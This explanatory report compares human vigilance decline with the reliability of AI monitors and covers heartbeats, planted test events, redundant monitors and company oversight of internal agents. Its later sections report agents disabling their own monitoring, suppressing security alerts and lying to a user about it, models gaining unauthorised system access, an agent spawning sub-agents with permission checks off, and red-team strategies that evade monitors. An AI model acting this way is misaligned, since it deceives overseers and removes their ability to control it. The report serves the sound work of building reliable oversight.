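The low-prevalence effect depends on how often targets appear, while the vigilance decrement depends on how long the person has been watching. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, explains that low prevalence usually reduces both hits and false alarms. People seem to require more evidence before they report a target, and they stop searching sooner when they haven't found one. Both changes can occur even when a person is rested, and a break does not make targets more common.

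Detection can also decline over time when targets are fairly common. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images for any that stayed on the screen slightly too long. Their detection rate fell during the task even though these targets made up 10% to 20% of the images. A person watching for a very rare event may therefore miss many events from the start and more as time passes.

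When targets are rare, it makes sense to require somewhat more evidence before reporting one, but less so when a miss is as serious as a missed cancer. People go wrong when they adjust to how rare the target is without allowing for the harm a miss would do.

Other misses are hasty responses. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), people who could correct their last answer caught many of their own mistakes. They had seen the target but had already given the usual answer, "absent". Haste probably explains more of the misses in a fast computer task than in a clinic, where a radiologist has more time to decide.

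### Which remedies worked

Some of the strongest evidence is for breaks. Mackworth's half-hour break restored detection completely, and in a later version of the clock test, 30-second breaks every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. But if nobody takes over during these short breaks, the source goes unwatched for about a tenth of the time. This could cancel out the benefit when events are brief, since detection in Mackworth's original experiment fell by only about a tenth.

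In a short history of the field, Noyes lists shorter shifts and feedback among the other measures that worked for Mackworth. Feedback is easy to give in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows when each signal occurred, but in most real jobs nobody can tell a watcher about a missed event until someone else discovers it.

Amphetamines also helped Mackworth's observers in the short term. In later experiments, caffeine, nicotine and amphetamine each reversed a similar decline in rats, and caffeine reduced one in jumping spiders. Stimulants may improve alertness, but they do not correct an observer's mistaken idea of how often events occur.

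People detect signals more accurately and quickly when the signals are more frequent. Training with frequent signals can also improve later performance, even when signals become rare. Adding artificial signals to a watch can help, but in clock tests this worked only when they resembled the real ones. It may also cause more false alarms. In a 1969 experiment that varied the share of targets from 2% to 36%, hits and false alarms both rose as targets became more common. The extra signals seem to work at least partly by making people more ready to respond.

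The evidence that cues help is more limited. In one half-hour task, visual cues to where a signal would appear raised sensitivity, but only when events came slowly. People detect a signal better when it is given as both a sound and a light than as either alone. Signals at regular intervals are also easier to detect, but watchers can rarely control when real signals appear.

Training can prevent the decline in some tasks. In one experiment, people practised for several hundred trials until they could recognise the target almost automatically, and their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. This approach needs a target that always looks the same, so it would be less useful for someone watching for any unusual behaviour.

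### Laboratory tasks and real jobs

The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that laboratory conditions largely cause the vigilance decrement. Experimenters make people watch something dull that they did not choose, and nothing bad happens when they miss a signal. People in real jobs may care more about the result, and they can often move around, talk or set their own pace. In one study of mammography, sensitivity to signs of cancer did not decline over time.

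Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines occur in realistic settings. Drivers of automated cars become worse at detecting critical events as a journey goes on, and researchers have found the same in surveillance and military monitoring. In a simulation of sentry duty, soldiers stood in a foxhole position for three hours and fired at silhouettes of enemy troops. They became slower to detect the targets, and the researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour. But most of these settings are simulations or jobs that require almost unbroken attention to a single source.

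Laboratory tasks may also underestimate how many events people miss in real work. Mackworth's clock made about 24 double jumps an hour, while a radar operator could fly many patrols without seeing a submarine. The low-prevalence effect would make such an operator likely to miss a blip even at the start of a watch. The same effect reconciles the two mammography results, because it can lead radiologists to miss 30% of cancers even if they stay equally sensitive throughout a session.

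## Whether AI monitors decline as people do

As a person watches Mackworth's clock for two hours, elapsed time, the number of decisions and memories of earlier steps increase together, so it is hard to tell which causes the decline in detection. For an AI monitor, elapsed time, the number of checks and accumulated context can vary separately. A monitor that checks once an hour makes 24 checks in a day, while one that checks every minute makes 24 in under half an hour. If the harness clears the context before each check, the context doesn't grow in either case.

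### Why time alone should not matter

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and monitoring does not change them. At each check, the model computes its answer only from those weights and the text or screenshot that the harness sends. If the harness restores the same starting state each time, the input changes only when the page does. Given the same page, the model is therefore as likely to raise an alarm at the thousandth check as at the first, however much time has passed.

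An AI monitor's hit rate and false-alarm rate should stay constant as long as the pages remain equally hard to judge. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, notes that the human decline depends on attention and physiology, which have no obvious counterpart in a "stateless next-token predictor".

A monitor with a constant error rate still makes more errors over a longer watch. Its performance can also change because the page grows longer, the harness adds notes to the saved state, or the provider updates the model. Small numerical differences on the provider's servers can change a borderline answer, but there is no reason for them to grow during the watch. If a monitor with a reset gets worse, the operator should look for a change in the source, the harness or the model.

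### What a growing history does

If the harness keeps the history, the model's input at the thousandth check includes the 999 earlier readings and its answers to them. The added text, the number of similar items and the model's earlier mistakes could each affect the next answer.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave 400 records, one per message, to the small model Qwen3-8B and kept its answers in the context. The model had to add two numbers, keep a running count, and report any record whose code had appeared before. Some codes reappeared after 5 or 40 steps. The model missed 7 of 120 repeated codes in the first half of the runs and 4 of 100 in the second. But it wrongly reported only 1 of 3,860 new codes as repeats in the first half and 39 of 3,740 in the second.

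By the standard formulas, the model's d′ fell from about 5.0 to 4.1 and its criterion from 0.95 to 0.28. It became worse at telling old codes from new ones and more prone to raise an alarm, whereas people usually become more cautious. The exact size of the change is uncertain because the first false-alarm rate is based on a single error. A repeat on another machine gave a similar result, with false alarms rising from 1 to 56.

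Serval notes that the experiment does not separate the effects of time, context length and the number of codes to remember. Time is an unlikely cause, since the model had no access to it except through the growing text. The context never exceeded 24,401 tokens, which was within the model's limit.

The running count stayed correct for all 8,000 steps in 20 runs. But when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step, the count went wrong in every run. In another test, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each message was preceded by a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps. A monitor waiting for "100 more likes" might benefit from a similar reminder of the starting number.

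*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of context length from that of earlier mistakes. The models looked up numbers and kept a running sum, and the experimenters edited their earlier answers. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. Planted errors lowered it further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. The Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that did not reason, removing older turns helped.

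An older experiment found that earlier errors had the same effect. It used the n-back task, in which a participant sees one letter at a time and says whether it matches the letter n steps earlier. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) found that some models were doing a different task from the one they were given. Other researchers had taken GPT-3.5's poor scores as evidence of a human-like limit on working memory.

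Gemma 2 27B began the 2-back task correctly, but about halfway through the 24 letters it drifted into comparing each letter with the one just before it instead of the one two back. It gave more answers of this kind when Hu and Lewis planted more of them in its history. Llama 3.1 70B, the best model in the study, kept to the 2-back task throughout. A third of the letters were targets, so the experiment did not test rare events. But it suggests how a monitor that wrongly dismisses one job listing could become more likely to dismiss the next.

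Asking for many judgments in one reply can cause similar problems. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models including GPT-5 repeat a simple operation, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. If errors were independent, each extra step would lower the chance of a perfect answer by the same factor. The chance fell faster than that in all 19 combinations of model and task, and collapsed at lengths between 7 and 344 steps, far below the models' context limits.

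In *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), models judged 25 unrelated items in one prompt. Moving the items to a different random batch changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and students' answers, but the models' overall ability to rank the items hardly changed. So a monitor that judges many log windows in one prompt could keep the same average sensitivity, but which windows it misses could depend on what else is in the prompt. Judging each window in a separate call avoids this.

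### "Cognitive fatigue" in language models

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, use the term "cognitive fatigue" for a decline in a model's output as it writes. Their Fatigue Index combines three signals, each scaled from 0 to 1:

FI = 0.40 × A + 0.35 × E + 0.25 × D.

- A rises as the model's last layer gives less attention to the prompt.
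- E rises as the model's uncertainty about the next token (its entropy) moves outside a chosen normal range, in either direction.
- D rises as the model's internal state moves away from its state at the end of the prompt.

The study tested nine open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and most of the results come from one of them, OPT-2.7B. Answers were at most 120 tokens long. The index correlated at 0.82 to 0.86 with how much an answer repeated itself, but at only about 0.4 when using the first 20 tokens alone.

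The rise in the Fatigue Index is very different from the vigilance decrement in people. The index rises sharply within the first five tokens, and Marwah and colleagues did not test whether models with a high index miss more events. Some of the rise may be normal, because the model divides its attention among more tokens as the text grows, and its internal state has to change as it writes new words.

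The index does identify repetitive text well. It scored 0.976 at picking out the most repetitive quarter of answers, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Entropy alone scored 0.954, which is unsurprising because repetitive text is easy to predict. Attention alone scored 0.307, worse than chance, although it has the largest weight in the index.

Marwah and colleagues call the term fatigue "an intentional analogy" and acknowledge that they validated the index only for repetition. This evidence does not show that the models become fatigued in the sense that matters for a watch. A monitor that answers "yes" or "no" also writes too little for the index to measure, and the index resets with each new call, even without any rest.

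An earlier demonstration, *Chatsparent* (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026), tried to reduce this fatigue. Repeating the prompt lowered the average index from 0.36 to 0.32, and periodically clearing older text lowered it to 0.34. These figures come from a single prompt and do not show whether the answer improved.

### Whether models miss more when targets are rare

People learn during a watch how rare the targets are. A model can get this information only from its instructions, its training or the history in its context. A monitor that resets before each check has no record of earlier checks that found nothing, so a long quiet period can't make it more cautious about reporting a target. A monitor that keeps its history might show something like the low-prevalence effect in people.

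No published study appears to have varied how rare targets are in the sequence a model is judging and then reported d′ and criterion. The closest test is *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), in which twelve models judged code, online comments and meals. Each model judged an item either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions, 90% of which had the same answer.

On average, the history moved the models about five percentage points toward the more common answer. The effect was roughly twice as large for items a model had been unsure about, and a mostly-"no" history had about 1.5 times the effect of a mostly-"yes" one. Fifty earlier turns had no more effect than five. This pattern fits a stricter criterion better than a growing loss of sensitivity, but Temkit did not report hits and false alarms separately. An event that occurs on one check in ten is also far more common than most events that monitors watch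 for.

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, found no such effect of "no" answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B four worked examples before it judged whether answers about videos were correct. The model accepted about as many answers as human judges did when three of the four examples were "no", and 20 to 30 percentage points more when three were "yes".

On one dataset, the published error counts show that mostly-"yes" examples made the model more likely to say "yes" without making it clearly better or worse at recognising correct answers. Its criterion was −1.1 with these examples, compared with between −0.1 and −0.2 with balanced or mostly-"no" examples. Its d′ was 0.8, compared with 0.4 to 0.9 for the others. However, there was only one mostly-"no" set, and *BiasICL* (2025) found that models judging medical images changed their answers almost in proportion to the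 share of positive examples.

Telling a model the base rate can also move its criterion. In *Represented but misread* (2026), adding a sentence about the share of AI-written texts changed the criterion by 0.42 on average and d′ by only 0.13. Suppose a monitor has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and a warning that the event is rare makes its criterion stricter by 0.42. Its hit rate would fall to 89% and its false-alarm rate to about 0.02%. With one event in 1,440 checks, its precision would rise from 40% to about 73%. A stricter criterion could therefore be useful unless missing an event would be very harmful.

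Mao varied rarity much more widely, making a tool fail at rates from one call in five to one in 10,000. But the study measured the length of three small models' explanations and the models' stated confidence, not whether they detected the failures. Neither measure showed a trend that Mao could distinguish from chance. At the three lowest rates, none of the 90 original runs contained a failure, so Mao had to plant one in each. Without that check, the runs could have been misread as evidence that the models didn't respond to failures.

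Researchers often assume that a model's error rates stay the same however rare its targets are. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that detect made-up citations, estimates that only 4% of GPT-5.1's alarms would be correct if 2% of citations were false. The estimate uses the same hit and false-alarm rates at every base rate. If the model judged citations in one long conversation and became more reluctant to flag them, it would probably have higher precision but miss more false citations.

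Events can also be rare in a model's training data. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), models identified typical anatomy correctly in 73% of images on average, but unusual anatomy in only 34%. Three medical students' accuracy fell less, from 91% to 83%. Clearing the context wouldn't fix this, because the model's expectations come from training.

### When the monitor leaves early

Laboratory vigilance tasks hardly measure early stopping, because participants are expected to keep watching until the experimenter ends the session. The nearest human result comes from visual search, where people give up on an image sooner when targets are rare. Early stopping is a major failure for AI monitors, and it accounted for most failures of the agent with the sleep tool in the 40-minute SentinelBench runs.

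A monitor that stops early can appear to be getting worse at recognising events. The monitor in the earlier example has a 5% risk of stopping in each ten-minute period, and so a 74% chance of lasting an hour. If it recognises 90% of events while it is running, it would catch only about 66% of the events that happen at the one-hour mark. A graph of its detection rate would resemble a vigilance decrement, although its ability to recognise events has not changed. Restarting it whenever it stops would restore the rate to 90%.

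Leaving out the runs that ended early can mislead in the other direction. If monitors tend to quit on confusing pages, the remaining runs will contain easier pages and detection will seem to improve. To test this fairly, researchers therefore have to report the share of monitors still watching alongside their hit and false-alarm rates.

### How the human and AI results compare

| | People | AI monitors |
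|---|---|---|
| Time on task | Detection falls, mostly within the first half-hour | Time alone should have no effect; with the history kept, false alarms rose in Serval's test |
| Rare targets | People miss a larger share of them | A mostly-"no" history caused a small shift toward "no" in Temkit's test; mostly-"no" examples had no clear effect in that of Ahmad and colleagues |
| Memory load | Sensitivity is most likely to fall when people must remember a standard and events come quickly | Long histories and earlier errors lower accuracy; reasoning protected some models from the effect of errors |
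| Position | People miss more events later in the watch | Models miss the most events in the middle of long transcripts |
| Remedies | Breaks, stronger signals and practice | Clearing the context, judging one item per call and giving exact reminders |

A person can rest for half an hour and still remember the task, but resetting an AI monitor, which takes almost no time, erases what it has seen. Pausing the monitor instead does nothing if the harness sends it the same history afterward.

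### An experiment to settle the question

A direct test would give monitors a sequence of 400 job listings and ask whether each one meets a condition. Some listings would be near misses, so that the monitors made enough errors to measure. The experimenter would vary three things independently:

- **Elapsed time.** The monitor would check every 15 seconds, finishing in 100 minutes, or every 3.6 minutes, finishing in 24 hours.
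- **Context.** The harness would clear the context before each check, keep the full history, or replace the history with unrelated text of the same length. In a fourth version, it would keep the history but correct the model's earlier answers.
- **Base rate.** The target would appear on 1% or 50% of the checks.

The instructions would be the same in every condition and would not mention the base rate. If a monitor tried to stop early, the harness would record the attempt and continue with the next check.

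At a base rate of 1%, each block of 100 checks would contain only one target, too few to measure a hit rate. But an experimenter can copy a model's context, which is impossible with a person. At the end of each block, the harness would make 40 copies of the context and show each copy one new listing. Twenty of these listings would contain the target and 20 would not. The harness would then discard the copies and continue the watch from the original context, so the extra targets would not change the base rate there.

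Fifty watches would provide 1,000 listings of each kind per block. With a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, the standard error of d′ would be about 0.07, or somewhat more if answers from the same watch were correlated. The experiment could detect a fall in d′ of about 0.2 between blocks. At 500 tokens per listing and $3 per million input tokens, the 50 watches with a full history would cost about $950 with prompt caching.

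Each monitor would rate its confidence from 1 to 6 instead of answering "yes" or "no". If the ratings show that the evidence varies more when the target is present, the experimenter can replace d′ with a measure given in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026),

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (s × z(H) − z(F)),

where s is the spread of the evidence without the target divided by its spread with the target. When the two are equal, dₐ is the same as d′.

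The listings should also range from obvious matches to obvious non-matches, so the experimenter can plot responses against the strength of the evidence, as McCarley and Yamani did with people. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies a similar method to language models. If a monitor began to miss even obvious matches, the cause would more likely be lapses like those in human observers.

If time alone has no effect, d′ and the criterion should stay the same in every block when the harness clears the context, at both speeds and both base rates. If d′ falls equally with the full history and with unrelated text, the length of the context is the likely cause. A larger fall with the full history would suggest that the content of the history matters. If correcting the earlier answers removed that difference, it would suggest that the model's own errors were the cause. A low-prevalence effect would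 make the criterion stricter at the 1% base rate, but only when the monitor kept its history.

People could do the 100-minute version with the same listings. The experimenter can't copy their memories, so each person would see only one target per block at the 1% base rate, and getting 200 targets per block would take 200 people.

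## Keeping a monitor reliable over days

An AI monitor may judge pages as well on the fifth day of a watch as on the first and still fail, because its login has expired, its harness has crashed or someone has switched it off. The user may not notice these failures, so during the watch the operator has to test both the monitor and the people who receive its alarms.

### Signs of life

The simplest safeguard is a heartbeat, a short message that the monitor sends at regular intervals while it is working. A separate program, preferably on another machine, alerts the operator when these messages stop.

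That program should tolerate an occasional lost message. If the monitor sends a heartbeat every minute and 1% of them get lost, alerting after every missing heartbeat would produce about 14 false alerts a day. Alerting only after three in a row are missing would produce about one false alert every two years, if the losses are independent, and would still reveal a dead monitor within a few minutes.

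If the harness sends a heartbeat at the start of each check, heartbeats will continue even when the page fails to load or the model returns an error. It is better to send the heartbeat after the model has made its decision, and to include something from the page, such as the number of job listings. If the site has logged the agent out, that number will drop to zero.

The number of alarms can also show whether a monitor is working. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the record of what the classifiers flagged. About 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with the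 models during that time.

Anthropic later had another model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high-risk, or about 3.6 a day. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people deliberately testing the models. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. A working classifier would probably have flagged many of the same conversations, so months without a flag should have looked suspicious. The deliberate tests could also have exposed the fault much earlier if someone had checked whether they raised flags.

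### Planting test events

A heartbeat does not show that the monitor would recognise the event. The operator can test this by planting an event and seeing whether an alarm arrives. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener decides, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional.

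The airport can then measure how many of these fictional threats each screener detects, and screeners learn about misses they would otherwise never hear of. The fictional threats also make targets less rare, which should reduce misses. An AI monitor that resets before each check gains nothing from the feedback or the extra targets, but its operator can still measure how many it detects. If the monitor keeps its history, planted events might make it more likely to raise alarms. The operator can avoid this by running the test on a copy of the monitor's context.

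The test's coverage depends on where the operator plants the event. A fake job listing added to the text that the harness sends to the model tests only the model's judgment. An email sent to a watched inbox also tests the login, the trigger, any filter and the message to the user. Operators can't add listings to someone else's website, so they may have to use a saved copy of the page, which won't show whether the real site's layout has changed. The harness also has to intercept the agent's response, or the agent will apply for a job that doesn't exist.

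### How many planted events are enough

Suppose a monitor misses a share p of events, and its errors are independent. The probability that it detects all n planted events is

(1 − p)^n.

This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. As with false alarms, an operator who sees no misses in n planted events can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. To show a miss rate below 1%, the operator needs about 300 planted events without a miss. The table shows how many more events the operator needs if the monitor misses one or two.

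| Misses in the test | To show a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 events | 59 events | 299 events |
| 1 | 46 events | 93 events | 473 events |
| 2 | 61 events | 124 events | 628 events |

The operator has to choose a row before the test begins, because adding events after each miss until the monitor passes would make the result look more certain than it is. The strictest version of the test also fails many good monitors. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of detecting 300 events in a row.

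Planting 300 events at ten a day takes a month. Planting one an hour during a five-day watch would give 120, enough to show a miss rate below 2.5% if the monitor detects them all. The operator would find out much sooner if the monitor stopped working altogether, because the monitor would miss the next planted event.

These figures apply only to events like the planted ones, and only if the planted events differ enough from one another for the monitor's errors to be independent. Real events may also be harder to recognise than any the operator thought to plant.

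Operators who use a language model to write test events can accidentally hide a monitor's weaknesses when they filter out faulty events. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) generated transcripts of agents that secretly pursued harmful goals, then filtered out faulty examples. They point out that a filter that looks for the same things as the monitor, using the same information, will probably share its blind spots. It would discard the examples the monitor can't recognise, and the monitor would then do well on the rest. They avoided this by telling the filter what the agent had planned, so it only had to confirm that the agent had carried out the plan.

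Storf and colleagues used 2,000 generated transcripts to choose the monitors' instructions, then tested the monitors on 7,500 transcripts from agents working in real software environments. The monitors detected some of the harmful behaviour in the new transcripts. But extensive tuning worked no better on these transcripts than trying a range of simple prompts, and further tuning led to overfitting, where the instructions fit the generated examples too closely. An operator who keeps adjusting a monitor until it passes the same planted tests also risks overfitting it to those tests.

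### What a second monitor adds

A second monitor can catch events that the first one misses. If each misses 10% of events and their errors are independent, only 1% of events will get past both.

Monitors built in similar ways are unlikely to make independent errors. Suppose two monitors cannot recognise the same 5% of events, perhaps because the word "Kubernetes" appears only in an attachment that neither opens. If each misses 10% of events overall and their other errors are independent, about 5.3% of events will get past both, whereas multiplying the miss rates gives 1%. Adding a third monitor with the same blind spot and miss rate would reduce the 5.3% only to 5.0%.

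The extra monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor checks once a minute with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, two independent monitors produce about 2.9 false alarms a day, compared with 1.4 from one. Nearly all of these disappear if the operator acts only when both monitors raise an alarm, but the pair in the example above would then miss about 15% of events.

Anthropic found a blind spot of this kind in April 2026, when it tested two versions of an overseer based on its model Claude Opus 4.6, one that reasoned before giving its verdict and one that did not. A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks looking for ways to get harmful actions past Anthropic's monitoring. Of ten moderately difficult strategies, five largely failed against the version without reasoning, and the equivalent of seven and a half failed against the version with it. The best strategy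 got past both versions almost every time, so running them side by side would have added almost no protection against it.

A second monitor helps more if it has different information from the first. A user waiting for a job to be posted could subscribe to the site's email alerts as well as using an agent. An operator watching a coding agent could check the network's record of which servers the agent contacted, as well as the transcript. Running the two monitors on different providers' servers also prevents one provider's outage from stopping both.

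### How AI companies monitor their own agents

Anthropic and OpenAI use overseers to review the agents that do their internal work. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, no other companies are known to have published information about reviewing agents' actions after the fact, which the paper calls offline monitoring.

Anthropic uses two kinds of overseer. One reads only what the agent writes, including its private reasoning, while the other also reads the agent's input. The table shows how much of Anthropic's internal traffic each covered in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

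| Internal traffic | What the overseer reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent harnesses | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with possible consequences, from common coding harnesses | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
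| All other traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The overseer that reads both also checks everything the other one flags. Sampling a quarter of the tool calls covers more than a quarter of what agents do, because each input usually contains the earlier part of the session. If an agent makes ten more such calls after a harmful action, Anthropic has about a 94% chance of sampling at least one of them. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance would be only 18% even with 100 later calls.

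A filter then removes common kinds of false alarm, and another step summarises what remains. Researchers read about 50 sessions a week and decide which to investigate further. Anthropic tested this part of the system in April by adding five harmful transcripts to a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. Because the test used only five transcripts, the true miss rate could be as high as 66%.

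Later results also suggest that the filter discards many real problems. According to thezvi's summary of the August figures in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true alarms. Anthropic had already reported two incidents in which an agent accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The overseer flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the filter prioritised more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

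The overseers detected most of the harmful transcripts in Anthropic's April tests, with some large exceptions. The table gives results for the overseer that reads both input and output and reasons before answering.

| Test material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Transcripts from an internal exercise | 5 of 5 |
| Generated transcripts of dangerous behaviour | 100% |
| Hard cases from MonitorBench | 87% |
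| The same, after 200,000 harmless tokens | 63% |
| The same, with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% |
| The best strategy found by METR's staff member | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The 32% result probably understates how well the overseer works in practice. Anthropic runs it many times during a session, so it usually reads a harmful action before much other text has followed. The hard cases came from only 20 transcripts, so their percentages are rough.

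An overseer can't catch problems in sessions it never reads, however high its detection rate. ai.rud.is describes a case in which Anthropic neither logged nor monitored an employee's use of AI. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic found out about these agents because one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

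Most of this monitoring happens after the agent has acted. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards. In July, after a disclosure by OpenAI, it investigated and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of agents.

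OpenAI has published less about how often its monitor fails. According to GovAI, OpenAI reports that the monitor flags every session that employees have flagged independently. This is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI wants companies to report what share of activity they monitor, how many test attacks reach a reviewer, how many of those the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes.

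### When an agent weakens its own monitoring

The agent being watched can also cause a monitor to lapse. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents doing routine engineering work took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent suppressed alerts to the security team. The other removed the monitor from a program and falsely told the user it had not.

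Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that OpenAI did not automatically stop either run. OpenAI had also seen several agents launch new deployments with monitoring turned off, and says it has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. It has instructed the automated reviewer for its coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to shut down workloads that do not meet its monitoring requirements.

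A heartbeat could have revealed the missing monitor, as long as the agent could not change the program that expected the heartbeat. It would not have revealed the suppressed alerts, because the monitor in that case kept running and recording its findings. To detect that failure, the operator would have needed to plant an event and check whether the alert reached a person.

### Alarm fatigue

People respond less often and more slowly to alarms that are usually false, an effect researchers call alarm fatigue. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, students decided whether to respond to alarms while working on another task. About 90% of them matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, so if half the alarms were true, they responded to about half.

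This can make a stricter monitor more useful even though it detects fewer events. If a monitor had a hit rate of 95% and a precision of 40%, someone who behaved like these students and could not tell true alarms from false ones would respond to only 38% of events. With the stricter criterion from the earlier example, the hit rate is 82% and the precision is 90%, so the same person would respond to 74%. The difference would be smaller if the person could quickly check each alarm against the source.

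Hospitals have the same problem with alarms from patient monitors. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses responded more slowly to an alarm the more of these they had been exposed to in the previous two hours.

The same limits apply to people who review AI agents. Storf and colleagues expect that even a slightly imprecise monitor would overwhelm reviewers, because harmful behaviour is rare. Suppose a company's agents produce a million exchanges a week and the overseer flags 1% of them, as Anthropic's does. Reviewers would face 10,000 flags a week. A filter that removed 95% would leave 500, ten times the number of sessions Anthropic's researchers read each week. A filter that cut the flags by a factor of 185 would leave a manageable 54, but reviewers would never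 see the true alarms it removed.

### Complacency

Reliable automation causes a different problem, which is that people stop checking it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on this effect, called automation complacency. It appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts too, and simple practice does not prevent it.

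In the best-known of these experiments, published in 1993, people worked on two tasks in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they were supposed to step in when the system missed a fault. They noticed only about a third of its misses when its reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the misses, so the faults were not hard to see.

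An operator who adds an AI monitor may therefore gain less than expected. Suppose an engineer who reads a log catches 70% of faults, and a new monitor also catches 70%. If their errors are independent, together they catch 91%. If the engineer stops reading because the monitor seems reliable, the total falls to 70%.

Better models could make this worse. Anthropic counts its employees' checks as part of its monitoring and argues that they review the work of its model Claude Mythos Preview because they know it often makes mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, employees will probably check less carefully, even though the remaining mistakes may be just as harmful.

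### Reviewing cases instead of keeping watch

One objection to relying on human reviewers is that it brings the vigilance problem back. A person watching an AI monitor that almost never fails has much the same job as Mackworth's observers.

A company can have reviewers judge selected cases instead of keeping watch. A reviewer with a list of 50 flagged sessions can read them in any order, take breaks and return to a difficult one. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* recommends that monitors score the severity of each case, so that people can find the most important failures in a large batch and choose their own threshold for a closer look. Real problems are also much more common among flagged cases. At a precision of 40%, two in five flagged cases would be real problems, compared with one in 1,440 checks for someone watching the source in the earlier example.

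This arrangement works less well if nearly all flagged cases are harmless, because reviewers then learn to expect false alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Reviewers also can't correct a miss if they see only what the monitor flags, so they could read some unflagged sessions too. Anthropic reports that when its researchers read transcripts from training and testing, they chose a substantial minority of them without relying on a model's score. They did not find many important misses. But random reading is a slow way to find rare events. If one unflagged session in 10,000 contained a serious problem, a reviewer who read 50 a week would need almost four years on average to find one.

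Planted cases can test the reviewers too. If five of the 50 sessions each week were planted and the reviewers escalated all of them, six weeks would be enough to show that they miss fewer than 10% of such cases. Showing that they miss fewer than 1% would take 60 weeks.
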